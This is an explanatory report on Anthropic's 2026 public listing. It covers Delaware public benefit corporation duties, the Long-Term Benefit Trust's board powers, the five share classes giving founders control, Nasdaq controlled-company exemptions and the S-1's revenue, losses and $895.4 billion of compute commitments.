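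In *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026) concluded that an informed and disinterested PBC board with a rational purpose should have "significant protection and flexibility." They are partners at Wilson Sonsini, Anthropic's law firm, and the ruling benefits their clients, but lawyers at other firms read it in much the same way. Greco and Guarnera describe section 365(b) as a statutory version of the business judgment rule, under which courts ordinarily don't second-guess directors who are informed and have no conflicts of interest.

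The decision is less helpful on the claim that matters most for Anthropic, that a board neglected its public benefit. Cook did not have to consider that claim because MPower's stockholders complained that they had received too little money. If plaintiffs have to show failings in how directors informed themselves about all three interests, a suit about the mission alone could fail for the same reason as one about price alone. The Court of Chancery is a trial court, and Delaware's Supreme Court may later take a different view.

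For now, the duty mostly affects how a board makes decisions. Greco and Guarnera advise PBC boards to inform themselves about each of the three interests and to record this in their minutes. Sidley warns boards not to treat the ruling as permission to skip these steps, since the committee's independence and its search for alternatives were important in winning the case. A board that follows this advice will be very difficult to sue, and it will have considered its mission at least briefly before every major decision.

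### A takeover bid

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, used Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter to explain to the Associated Press what a PBC charter can do. Musk had offered far more than the Twitter directors' advisers thought the company was worth. In Gadinis's view, because Twitter was an ordinary company, rejecting the offer would have breached the directors' duties even if they had thought Musk "the wrong guy to police the public square." The directors of a PBC could have weighed the premium against the likely effect on users and on public debate.

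Gadinis states the ordinary director's duty strongly. The Revlon rule governs how a board sells control once it is selling, and does not force a board to accept a high offer. Ordinary and PBC boards differ most clearly when a sale is already under way. An AI company might receive one bid of $100 a share from a buyer that plans to close its safety research and another of $90 from a buyer that would keep it. An ordinary board that was selling control would have to take the $100 unless it doubted that the bidder could pay. A PBC board could accept the $90 if it was informed and disinterested and had considered the stockholders' loss along with everything else.

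The board could also accept the $100 offer. *Drakes Landing* removed the obligation to take the highest price but did not oblige boards to prefer the better owner. If judges adopt the closer scrutiny that Cook left open, a PBC board that gives up a large premium may have to show that its choice was reasonable, which is a stricter test than waste.

Investors may see this freedom as a drawback. Anthropic's directors may sell control for less than the best available price, which stockholders in an ordinary company can expect to receive. This concern is partly theoretical, because the LTBT elects most of the directors and a bidder can't win control by buying shares alone.

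### Dropping PBC status

These duties last only while the company remains a PBC. To give up that status, the company must amend its charter, with the approval of the board and of holders of a majority of the voting power.

Delaware has made it easier for companies to become PBCs and to stop being them. When the state created PBCs in 2013, an ordinary company needed the approval of 90% of every class of shares to become one. Delaware lowered this to two-thirds of the votes in 2015 and to a simple majority in 2020, according to Wilson Sonsini, which described the last change as a way to help more companies become PBCs. Until 2020 a PBC also needed two-thirds of the votes to convert back, according to Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020). A simple majority is now enough, and this also applies to mergers that exchange a PBC's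 shares for those of an ordinary company, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. The 2020 act also abolished appraisal rights in conversions. These had let dissenting stockholders ask a court to set a fair value for their shares and have the company pay it.

The PBC rules have not changed since, but Delaware amended its general company law in 2025 to protect deals involving conflicts of interest if disinterested directors approve them. That protection covers PBCs, and Cook remarked that he would almost certainly have dismissed the MPower suit on this ground too. The next amendments took effect on 1 August 2026 and dealt with votes on the number of authorised shares, the dissolution of companies and the revival of nonstock corporations (Richards, Layton & Finger, *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law*, 2026).

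The shoe company Allbirds showed in 2026 how quickly a listed PBC can give up that status. Its charter named environmental conservation as its public benefit. On 15 April it announced $50 million in financing to become an AI computing provider called NewBird AI, and asked its stockholders to remove the references to that benefit, as Fortune (2026) reported. Seven weeks later they approved the charter amendment by 26,898,660 votes to 28,038, or 99.9% in favor, according to Allbirds' *Form 8-K* (2026). They also approved the sale of the shoe business, which had been losing money, at the same meeting.

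Allbirds was failing and giving up the business its public benefit was tied to, so its case is weak evidence of how investors would treat a profitable PBC. But Dammann argues that profitable PBCs are at risk too. If one forgoes large profits for its mission, a buyer could take control, convert it into an ordinary company, stop spending on the mission and sell the shares for more than it paid.

The simplest defence is a charter clause that requires more than a simple majority vote to drop public-benefit status or change the stated benefit. Only four of the nineteen PBCs in the study had one. Thirteen of the other fifteen used such clauses to protect different parts of their charters, so their lawyers knew about them. Nine of the nineteen had shares with extra votes, which typically keep founders in control and so protect the mission as long as the founders believe in it. Eleven had at least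 one of the two safeguards.

Anthropic has shares of this second kind. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the single Class F share belonging to the co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. Under the statutory rule, the co-founders alone could therefore supply the majority needed to end Anthropic's PBC status, and the public stockholders could not end it without them. The co-founders would still need the approval of the board, where directors chosen by the LTBT hold a majority. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust, describe the PBC form as only the company's "first step" towards committing itself to its mission.

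### PBCs that listed before Anthropic

Laureate Education, which runs universities, became the first listed PBC in February 2017. By 2026 nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs had listed or were planning to, according to the law firm Weil. Those already trading were all much smaller than Anthropic.

Veeva Systems, which makes software for drug companies, is unusual because it was already public when it became a PBC. It listed in 2013 and converted on 1 February 2021, the first listed company to do so, according to Miseta (2021). ImpactAlpha reported that 99% of Veeva's stockholders supported the change. The company had told them that converting might attract funds that look for responsibly run companies, and its general counsel, Josh Faddis, said that Veeva did not see the conversion as a trade-off in financial performance. The shares had also risen fourteenfold since 2013, which presumably made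 investors inclined to trust management.

Veeva's chosen benefit is to make the industries it serves more productive and to create high-quality jobs. A software company with those aims will mostly do what it would have done anyway. Lemonade, an insurer, and Warby Parker, which sells glasses, were PBCs when they listed, and their social commitments are more distinct from their business. Lemonade gives charities some of the premiums left over after claims, and Warby Parker distributes a pair of glasses for each pair it sells. Investors can count these gifts and estimate their cost.

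Anthropic's benefit is harder to price because it concerns the company's main product. Delaying a model for the sake of responsible development could cost a large part of a quarter's revenue. Veeva's stockholders supported a benefit that cost them almost nothing, so their support is weak evidence of what Anthropic's stockholders will tolerate.

Early PBC listings sold well. Vital Farms, an egg producer, raised $204 million in 2020 and its shares then rose 60%, according to the law firm Morrison & Foerster, which thought a carefully worded mission was part of the appeal. But new shares of all kinds were rising that summer, and a good first month is weak evidence of how shares will perform in later years.

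Dammann has made the most complete comparison of listed PBCs with other companies. He matched each of the seventeen PBCs for which he had financial data with twenty ordinary Delaware companies of similar size that had been listed for equally long, 340 in all. The PBCs lost an average of 17 cents a year for each dollar of assets, and the ordinary companies lost 12 cents. Investors valued the PBCs somewhat more highly in relation to their assets. Neither difference was statistically significant. The PBCs also paid lower dividends and had smaller liabilities, at 12% of assets against 24%, and both of these differences were statistically significant.

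Dammann suggests that PBCs may be keeping money back for their social aims, but calls this conjecture. The matching did not account for industry, so the PBCs may just have been in businesses that borrow less. The figures also cover only the first calendar year in which each company traded as a PBC, so they can't show whether those companies later did better or worse than others, or whether they kept to their missions. With only seventeen companies, even a fairly large difference in profits could have gone undetected.

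The PBCs also did not score significantly better than the matched companies on environmental, social and governance ratings, though many scholars doubt that such ratings measure anything useful. Their charters protected directors from stockholders' lawsuits and pressure about as much as the matched companies' charters did. Charters were more likely to protect the mission when the law firm on the deal had worked on PBC listings before, but most of the law firms had not. Dammann concludes that PBCs are still experimenting and that lawmakers should wait before tightening the rules.

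Research on private companies has far more data. Chen and Mezzanotti (2026), in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, studied every Delaware PBC and found that they raise venture capital at twice the rate of ordinary companies, partly because some investors want social benefits as well as returns. Investment in PBCs rose when venture firms raised funds dedicated to social impact, and fell after states adopted policies against that kind of investing. Anthropic's private rounds fit the finding, but private investors choose which companies to back and can negotiate terms. Many of its stockholders will now be index funds, which buy whatever their index contains, regardless of mission.

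## Who controls the company after the listing

The balancing duty leaves the directors of a PBC so much freedom that a great deal depends on who chooses them. Delaware's PBC rules do not cover this. In most companies the stockholders elect the whole board with one vote per share, so anyone who buys enough shares can replace the directors. Anthropic gave up that arrangement in 2023, while it was still private, and moved further from it just before the listing. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), who have no financial stake in the company, can now fill four of the board's seven seats, and the seven co-founders have enough votes to fill the other three.

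### The 2023 design

Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who drafted the trust, wrote in 2023 that Anthropic saw it as a "modest experiment". The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, whose main purpose is to elect directors. The board had five members at the time, and the trustees were to elect one at first, then two and finally three, as time passed or Anthropic raised set amounts of money.

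Most trusts benefit particular people, such as children whose parents left them money, and those people can go to court if the trustees manage the trust badly. The LTBT is a purpose trust, which has a purpose instead of beneficiaries. Its purpose matches the company's, so the trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. Since no beneficiary can sue a careless trustee, the trust agreement gives that right to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The public cannot enforce the LTBT's purpose or the directors' balancing duty.

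The LTBT has five voting trustees. Anthropic chose the first ones, and the trustees now choose their own successors. They serve one-year terms, so their colleagues decide each year whether to keep them. Before appointing anyone, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. The trustees may ask the company for any information they reasonably need, but it can refuse on some grounds, such as protecting customers' confidential data.

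Anthropic must also notify the trustees before it takes certain major steps. Under the charter in force in early October 2026, these included the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model or of most of the company's shares, according to the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The notice gives the trustees time to act, but only through the directors they have elected. The trust can therefore stop company decisions, as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story in German, says, but only indirectly. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, pointed out that under the S-1, the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy.

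The lawyers provided three ways to amend the trust. The trustees and the stockholders could amend it together. Until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board, they could also amend it with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders, well over half, could amend it without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues called this last route "a kind of failsafe" for stockholders against the trustees. The required supermajority was to grow over time because they expected the need for commitment to grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

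### Stein-Perlman's objection

Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote about AI companies for the site AI Lab Watch, thought the failsafe might defeat the purpose of the trust. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, he pointed out that Anthropic had not published the size of the supermajority. A few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might control enough votes to reach it. Trustees who knew that investors could abolish the trust might also avoid doing anything investors disliked, so the investors might never need to use that power. He argued that publishing the percentages would do Anthropic very little harm unless they were embarrassing.

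One reader replied that calling the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) "powerless" was a huge overstatement, because the trust could clearly appoint directors and legal limits on that power did not remove it. The reader would have accepted the word only if a simple majority of stockholders could override the trustees, which the reader thought very unlikely. Another reader suggested that Anthropic might be keeping the details quiet because the trust's powers were strong and would worry investors who had seen OpenAI's board fire its chief executive.

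In June 2024 Stein-Perlman obtained Anthropic's charter from the state of Delaware and published the missing numbers in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. From November 2025, stockholders could change the LTBT's rights in the charter in either of two ways:

- with 85% of the voting power, not counting Class T; or
- with separate approval from three groups, namely 75% of the founders' voting common stock, half of the Series A preferred stock bought by early investors, and 75% of the other voting preferred stock.

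Until then the thresholds were lower, at 75% of the voting power or a simple majority of each group. Under either route, three-quarters of the directors also had to agree. On a board of five that meant four votes, so at least two of the three directors elected by the LTBT would have had to vote to weaken it.

Much of the objection fails on these numbers. Two big investors could hardly have reached 85% by themselves, particularly as some of the stock sold to investors had no votes. Stein-Perlman later commented that he tentatively found the threshold "super reasonable". He had also worried about the stockholders' right to enforce the trust, until someone told him it was normal under Delaware law and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules.

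His remaining worry was the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The question was still open more than two years later. The charter as amended in September 2026 contained no clause letting stockholders override the LTBT, and it allowed Class T to be converted into ordinary shares only with the LTBT's consent. After reading it, loops inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was still private. The LTBT also apparently belonged to a voting agreement, likewise private, that might have limited its choice of directors.

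### The trustees and their directors

The trustees' power also depends on whether they use it. They planned to elect their first director in the autumn of 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the election of Jay Kreps until May 2024. The trustees gained the right to elect a majority of the board in November 2024, after the company reached the last fundraising milestone, but they took well over a year to use that right fully. The board later grew to seven seats, four of them for the LTBT to fill, and the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026. Kreps resigned in May, probably over a conflict of interest, and by early October the trustees had not replaced him.

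Directors elected by the LTBT therefore seem to have outnumbered the others for only a few weeks before the autumn of 2026. In early October the LTBT had elected three of the six directors: Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and the former White House official Chris Liddell. The other three were Dario and Daniela Amodei, elected by the common stockholders, and Yasmin Razavi, elected by investors with preferred stock. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so while the seat was empty Dario Amodei would have decided any vote in which the LTBT's directors opposed the rest.

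The LTBT itself had an empty seat when Anthropic filed its S-1. Its four trustees are:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in the summer of 2026; and
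- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who shared in the discovery that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and who joined in October.

Anthropic's S-1 lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, before national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees' backgrounds clearly cover the last three. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology, and has written about whether other scientists can reproduce research done with AI. But none of the four made their name in AI safety. Paul Christiano, an earlier trustee who had made his name in the field, left in April 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, described the LTBT as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body."

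That is a fair description of its members, and it matters because the trustees have to choose directors who can tell whether management has judged a model's safety well. The trustees do not have to judge safety themselves, but one who knows the field would find it easier to choose those directors.

The empty seat also raises a concern about trustees taking jobs at Anthropic. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the seat belonged to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, who left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic while they serve, but if they can expect a senior job there afterwards, they have a reason to stay on good terms with the managers supervised by the directors they appoint. A waiting period between the two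 roles would be a simple way to address this.

### Five classes of shares

In August 2026 The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic planned to give its co-founders extra votes for the first time, to help protect them from outside stockholders. Years of fundraising had reduced the founders' combined stake to a small minority, so they needed a special arrangement to keep control. In late September Reuters obtained the draft S-1, in which Anthropic described the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Ya Libnan's reprint of the story, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

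The S-1 that Anthropic published on 26 October has five classes of common stock. Only Class A was for sale to the public.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share; at most 49.9% of the general vote while Class F exists | Full | Nothing; it does not convert into another class |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on "certain limited matters" | None | No end date reported |
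| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None | Fewer than three co-founders in that company for 90 days |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google; also the Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None | No end date |

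The "general vote" covers matters put to stockholders as a whole, including the election of the directors the LTBT does not choose. Economic rights are rights to dividends and to a share of the company's assets.

As Popular AI warned, the percentages for Class F and Class T cannot be added together, because they apply to different votes. The founders have 50.1% of the general vote, in which the LTBT has no say. Only the LTBT elects the directors for its own board seats.

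Technology founders often keep control of their companies when they go public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cited the finance professor Jay Ritter's count that 15 of 31 US technology IPOs in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Across all industries, 41% of IPOs did, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Companies with more than one class usually give founders shares with perhaps ten votes each, so a founder who sells or gives away enough of them loses control. The votes of Anthropic's Class F shares instead rise with the number of Class A votes, so their holders keep 50.1% of the vote however many new shares Anthropic sells and however many of their own they give away.

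### How the founders use Class F

The single Class F share belongs to a limited liability company, the Founder LLC. Popular AI names its members as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. They decide by majority how to vote the share, so any four can control its vote while all seven remain members.

If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the Class A holders in effect decide. For example, if Class A splits 60% to 40% in favour of a proposal, Class F's 50.1% of the vote splits the same way, and the proposal passes by 60% to 40% overall. Deadlock should be rare with seven founders and a yes-or-no question, since one side will normally have at least four votes. It becomes more likely if some founders abstain or if their number falls to six or four.

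The founders' 50.1% share of the general vote ends once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. This limits how long their control can last, because they cannot simply sell it or pass it on to heirs. But the limit comes late enough that, with three founders left, a majority of two would decide how to cast the entire 50.1%.

### The founders' pledge and the Public Benefit Fund

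Each of the seven has pledged to give away 80% of their equity in Anthropic. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth $19.9 billion at the IPO price of $83. If they all keep the pledge, they will give away about $112 billion of stock at that price and keep roughly $4 billion each.

The pledge would weaken the founders' financial interest in a high share price without affecting their control. The donated Class A shares will carry their votes to the recipients, but the founders will still have Class F. Lichtenberg calculated that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how the Founder LLC votes.

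Some people will find this reassuring, because it leaves power with people who have already given up most of the money they could make by misusing it. But investors usually prefer the people in charge to own a lot of stock, so that they too lose money on bad decisions. A founder with $4 billion in shares still has a lot to lose, but the seven together would own only about 2.6% of the company.

Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, which is separate from the LTBT. It announced the fund in mid-October, a little over a week before it published the S-1. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the IPO price. Anthropic says they make up 5% of the company, which must be a fully diluted figure that counts shares staff and others have a right to receive. They would be about 6.5% of the 13.09 billion shares used for the Delaware law calculations.

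Anthropic has said little about what the fund will do. It mentioned large donations to nonprofits and "direct distributions to specific populations" in a passage quoted by Reece (2026), who found the plan "a little mysterious." Kahn gave the example of workers who lose their jobs to automation. Because Class N shares have no votes, the fund does not give the company's managers another block of votes. When the fund sells shares, they will generally become Class A shares, which the buyers can vote. That would slightly reduce the voting weight of each existing Class A share, but not the founders' 50.1%.

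### Three votes

Suppose a pension fund owns 10% of Class A. The class has 49.9% of the general vote, so the fund has 4.99%.

The founders start with 50.1% of the vote and add the votes from their own Class A shares. Together they own about 1.68 billion of Anthropic's 13.09 billion shares, or 12.8%. If all the shares were Class A, this stake would add 6.4 percentage points, bringing the founders to 56.5% of the vote. If some are Class N, the founders' share of the vote is higher. After giving away 80% of their stock, they would have about 51.4%.

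In the election of an ordinary director, the founders win whenever they agree. If every other Class A holder voted against their candidate, the candidate would still win by 56.5% to 43.5%. Anthropic told buyers in the S-1 that Class A holders would generally be unable to affect the outcome of any such vote "regardless of how they vote." If the founders deadlocked, however, the pension fund's 10% of Class A would count for 10% of the whole vote, about twice its normal weight.

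The trustees elect the Class T directors and can remove those they have elected. Neither the pension fund nor the founders have a vote. The founders can still influence the trustees, since the 2023 design requires the trustees to consult the chief executive, Dario Amodei, when they choose new trustees, and they can also informally ask his opinion of a possible director.

In 2024, the LTBT could be changed or ended by a very large majority of stockholders, or by the founders and preferred investors acting together. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as having moved this power, and says the founders "with the employees" can now overrule the LTBT.

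The voting percentages support part of this reading. While Class F exists, Class A holders together have 49.9% of the general vote. If the override depends on that vote, investors can no longer use it without the founders, even if it requires only a simple majority, and they would fall far short of the 85% that Stein-Perlman found.

The employees' part fits what is known about Class E, the only class that Anthropic created for staff. Anthropic wrote that it votes only on "certain limited matters", which Popular AI described as specified protections. A vote on the LTBT's future would be an obvious use for it, and would mean that the founders could not overrule the trustees on their own. But neither Anthropic's summary of its share classes at the front of the S-1 nor KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters account of the governance plan, includes the size of the vote required. If 51% of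 employees is enough, the founders could probably win any serious dispute, but if it takes 85%, a safety-minded minority of the staff could protect the trustees.

If Mowshowitz is right, the override, which in 2023 protected investors from trustees who neglected their money, now protects the company's founders and staff from trustees they disagree with. Employees may care more about the mission than outside investors do, and a hostile buyer can't acquire their votes by buying shares. But many of them own a lot of Anthropic stock, and most work for managers whom the founders appointed. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board gave way (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's trustees would have to expect something similar if their directors dismissed Dario Amodei, and the staff would also have a formal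 vote.

### What a controlled company may skip

Nasdaq calls a listed company "controlled" if one person, group or company has more than half of the votes to elect directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the LTBT's power over the board, according to KSL. It would therefore presumably remain controlled even if the founders' share came to an end.

A controlled company may skip three of the exchange's governance rules:

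- most of its directors must be independent, meaning that they have no job at the company or other close tie to it;
- independent directors must set the pay of its executives; and
- independent directors must choose or recommend the candidates for its board.

A controlled company must still follow the remaining rules. It needs an audit committee of at least three directors, all independent, to oversee its accounts and outside auditor. Its independent directors must meet regularly without managers present. It also needs a code of conduct, and its stockholders must approve certain large issues of new shares, though at Anthropic the founders would normally decide such a vote.

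Nasdaq also bars listed companies from reducing the voting rights of their existing public stockholders, for example by issuing new shares with extra votes. This helps explain why Anthropic planned to issue Class F immediately before completing the IPO, when it would have no public stockholders, since creating the same share a year later would have been much harder.

KSL reported that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles nominations and corporate governance. An executive could not normally sit on that committee. Her presence makes little difference to who fills the three ordinary seats, since the founders' votes decide them. It matters more for the committee's other work, which at most companies includes reviewing the performance of the board, because the directors she now helps to assess are supposed to supervise her.

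Anthropic also set up a safety and risk committee, which Nasdaq does not require. The LTBT elected both committee members, Narasimhan and Liddell, to the board, and it also chose Hastings, the lead independent director. The trustees, rather than the founders or investors, therefore chose the people formally responsible for questioning management about safety. However, neither committee member has a background in AI research.

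### Is this a good way to run such a company?

The best argument for the design is that an ordinary listed company would do little to protect the mission. Directors who depend on investors for re-election will usually give them what they want, and Delaware law lets them. At Anthropic, most directors depend for their seats on people who gain nothing when the share price rises. An activist investor who wanted the company to cut its safety research and release models faster could buy every Class A share that the founders don't own and still not win a board seat.

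It also helps that the founders and the board must both agree to change the company's charter, so neither the founders nor the trustees' directors can change it alone. Buyers knew this before they paid because the S-1 describes the structure on its cover, and those who wanted a say could have bought shares in other companies.

Investors complain that they have too little power. Kahn reported the view that the founders' votes and the LTBT together leave public stockholders little say in the company's direction. If Anthropic's management performs badly, the owners of most of the company cannot replace it. They would have to persuade the founders or the trustees to act, or sell their shares. Fried made a similar complaint to Fortune about Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, saying that the independent directors who guarded its mission "couldn't easily be removed."

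People who worry about AI safety have nearly the opposite complaint, that the LTBT has too little power over the founders. Nearly all its influence comes from choosing directors, and it has been slow to choose them. If the founders and employees can overrule it, it will be weakest when they are united and mistaken, which is when it is most needed. Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, discussed with Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School the related question of what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. A structure that denies investors control removes one source of pressure, but the founders still face others, including rivals, customers and nearly $900 billion of spending commitments.

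The second complaint is more serious for anyone judging Anthropic by its stated purpose. Investors knowingly gave up their votes and can sell their shares, but the public never agreed to the arrangement and has no shares to sell. The LTBT is the only part of the structure meant to represent the public. For now, the design relies mainly on trust in seven people, with the trustees as a partial check on them. That check would be stronger if the LTBT's board seats were filled promptly and any override required a large majority of the staff.

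### After the founders

Once the founders leave and Class F ends, Class A holders will control the general vote, and the pension fund, with 10% of Class A, will have 10% of that vote. Class A holders will still elect only the minority of directors whom the LTBT does not choose. Mowshowitz expects the LTBT to run Anthropic then. It will at least be the most powerful body in the company, though it will still have to work through the directors it chooses.

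At the same time, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Large American companies have mostly abandoned this arrangement, known as a staggered board, because it makes directors less responsive to stockholders. Companies have traditionally used it to slow hostile takeovers, since a buyer can replace only about a third of the directors each year. Anthropic's ordinary seats are already a minority, so the delay adds only a little protection. The staggered board will mostly make the directors elected by the public harder to replace, just as public stockholders first get the votes to do so.

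Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the Class T share ends up with someone who has no duty to the mission. KSL reported that the directors would still have to follow the charter's "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose." Those provisions include the balancing duty, with its lenient test. Without the LTBT, Anthropic's mission would have about the same legal protection as that of any other listed PBC.

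## Disclosing the business and its dangers

Anthropic's founders and trustees can ask its staff what is happening inside the company, but everyone else relies on what it publishes. To sell shares to the public, Anthropic had to describe its finances and the dangers of its business in its S-1, and buyers can sue if the S-1 misled them.

### How the S-1 became public

American law forbids a company to offer shares to the public before it has filed a registration statement, and the SEC defines "offer" so broadly that an enthusiastic interview with the chief executive can count as one. Rule 135 under the Securities Act makes a narrow exception for a short notice of a planned offering. The notice may give basic facts, such as the kind of shares and the expected timing, but may not name the underwriting banks. In its notice of 1 June, Anthropic disclosed less than the rule allows, stating little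 more than that it planned to sell common stock and that the notice was "not an offer to sell securities".

The SEC's staff then reviewed the draft in private, which usually takes several rounds of comments and revisions. The SEC publishes its comment letters and the company's replies no sooner than 20 business days after the registration statement takes effect, which for Anthropic means mid-December at the earliest. The letters should show which of Anthropic's warnings the staff asked for.

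The draft leaked, and Reuters had seen a version by late September. Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026) relayed its main figures. On 21 October, Reuters' *Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion* (2026) added the results for the first half of the year.

AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must publish its S-1, along with every confidential draft, at least 15 days before its roadshow begins. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October, so its roadshow could start on 10 November at the earliest. The rule gives ordinary investors some time to read the prospectus. Large institutions still have a head start because companies may brief them privately before filing, as Anthropic's finance chief was doing in August.

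Anthropic left the price and number of shares blank on the cover of the first public version of the prospectus, and warned there that the information "may be changed." The cover also states that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor checked the prospectus for accuracy, and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

Anthropic filled the gaps in amendments. Rijo (2026) writes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that a first amendment usually answers the SEC's comments or updates the accounts. Anthropic's first amendment, filed on 2 November, added unaudited third-quarter results. In another, filed on 10 November, the first day the roadshow could begin, the company announced that it had met one of its own safety thresholds.

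### Too large for the lighter rules

In 2012 Congress created lighter rules for "emerging growth companies" to make listing cheaper for smaller businesses. A company can qualify if its revenue in its last financial year was below $1.235 billion. Anthropic's 2024 revenue of $386 million was below that limit, but its 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, so it left the "emerging growth company" box on the S-1's cover unticked.

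Anthropic therefore had to provide three years of audited accounts instead of two, and to say more about what it pays its executives. Its outside auditor must also check its financial controls sooner, whereas an emerging growth company can delay that check for up to five years. Anthropic could still use the confidential review, which the SEC opened to companies of every size in 2017.

The extra year of accounts matters less than usual because Anthropic has grown so fast. Its revenue for all of 2023 was $41 million, about what it took in every five hours by the third quarter of 2026.

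### What the accounts revealed

In February Anthropic announced run-rate revenue of $14 billion, which the S-1 later showed was three times its revenue for all of 2025. The quarterly results show that revenue then largely caught up with the run rate. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | Loss of $1.7 billion |
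| Second | $11.6 billion | Profit of $974 million |
| Third | $17.0 billion | Loss of $567 million |

The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest, taxes and changes in the value of financial instruments. Over the nine months, Anthropic lost about $1.3 billion on this measure, or 4% of its revenue.

Computing power is Anthropic's largest cost. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese account of the S-1, computing and infrastructure cost $7.3 billion in 2025, far more than its revenue. In the first half of 2026 they cost $8.9 billion, a little over half of revenue.

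Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion spent on computing capacity bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, as Nolan reported.

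About 80% of revenue in the first half came from customers who pay for what they use. These customers can easily cut their spending, though so far they have increased it greatly. By the end of September, existing customers were spending about nine times as much as before, and about 250 customers had each spent over $10 million in a year.

### $895.4 billion of commitments

Anthropic's promised spending is far less flexible than its customers' spending. Its purchase commitments and leases came to $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Press reports in October had given very different totals because the first S-1 left the total blank and reporters added up different contracts. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gave $441 billion in its headline, Huxiu counted more than $530 billion, and *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gave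 $750 billion.

Roughly $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in disclosed commitments covers deals that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). The other $682 billion or so is harder to escape. But the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

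The payments also stretch over many years. Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September, just over four times its third-quarter revenue. It could cover that from the $146.6 billion it had available at the end of September in cash, short-term investments and an unused credit line. If that line was the $15 billion facility it had been arranging, its cash and investments came to about $132 billion, almost the same as in June.

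Nearly half of the $895.4 billion is due before the end of 2030, or roughly $100 billion a year. Anthropic would have to grow its revenue well beyond the third-quarter level, or raise more money, to pay that and its other costs.

Some contracts set minimum payments regardless of demand. Mills reported that missing certain payments could also put Anthropic in default on other agreements, allowing lenders to demand early repayment and suppliers to cut off its computing power. Anthropic also admitted that it had underestimated its needs in the past, which helps explain the expensive short-notice purchases. It now risks paying for machines it can't use.

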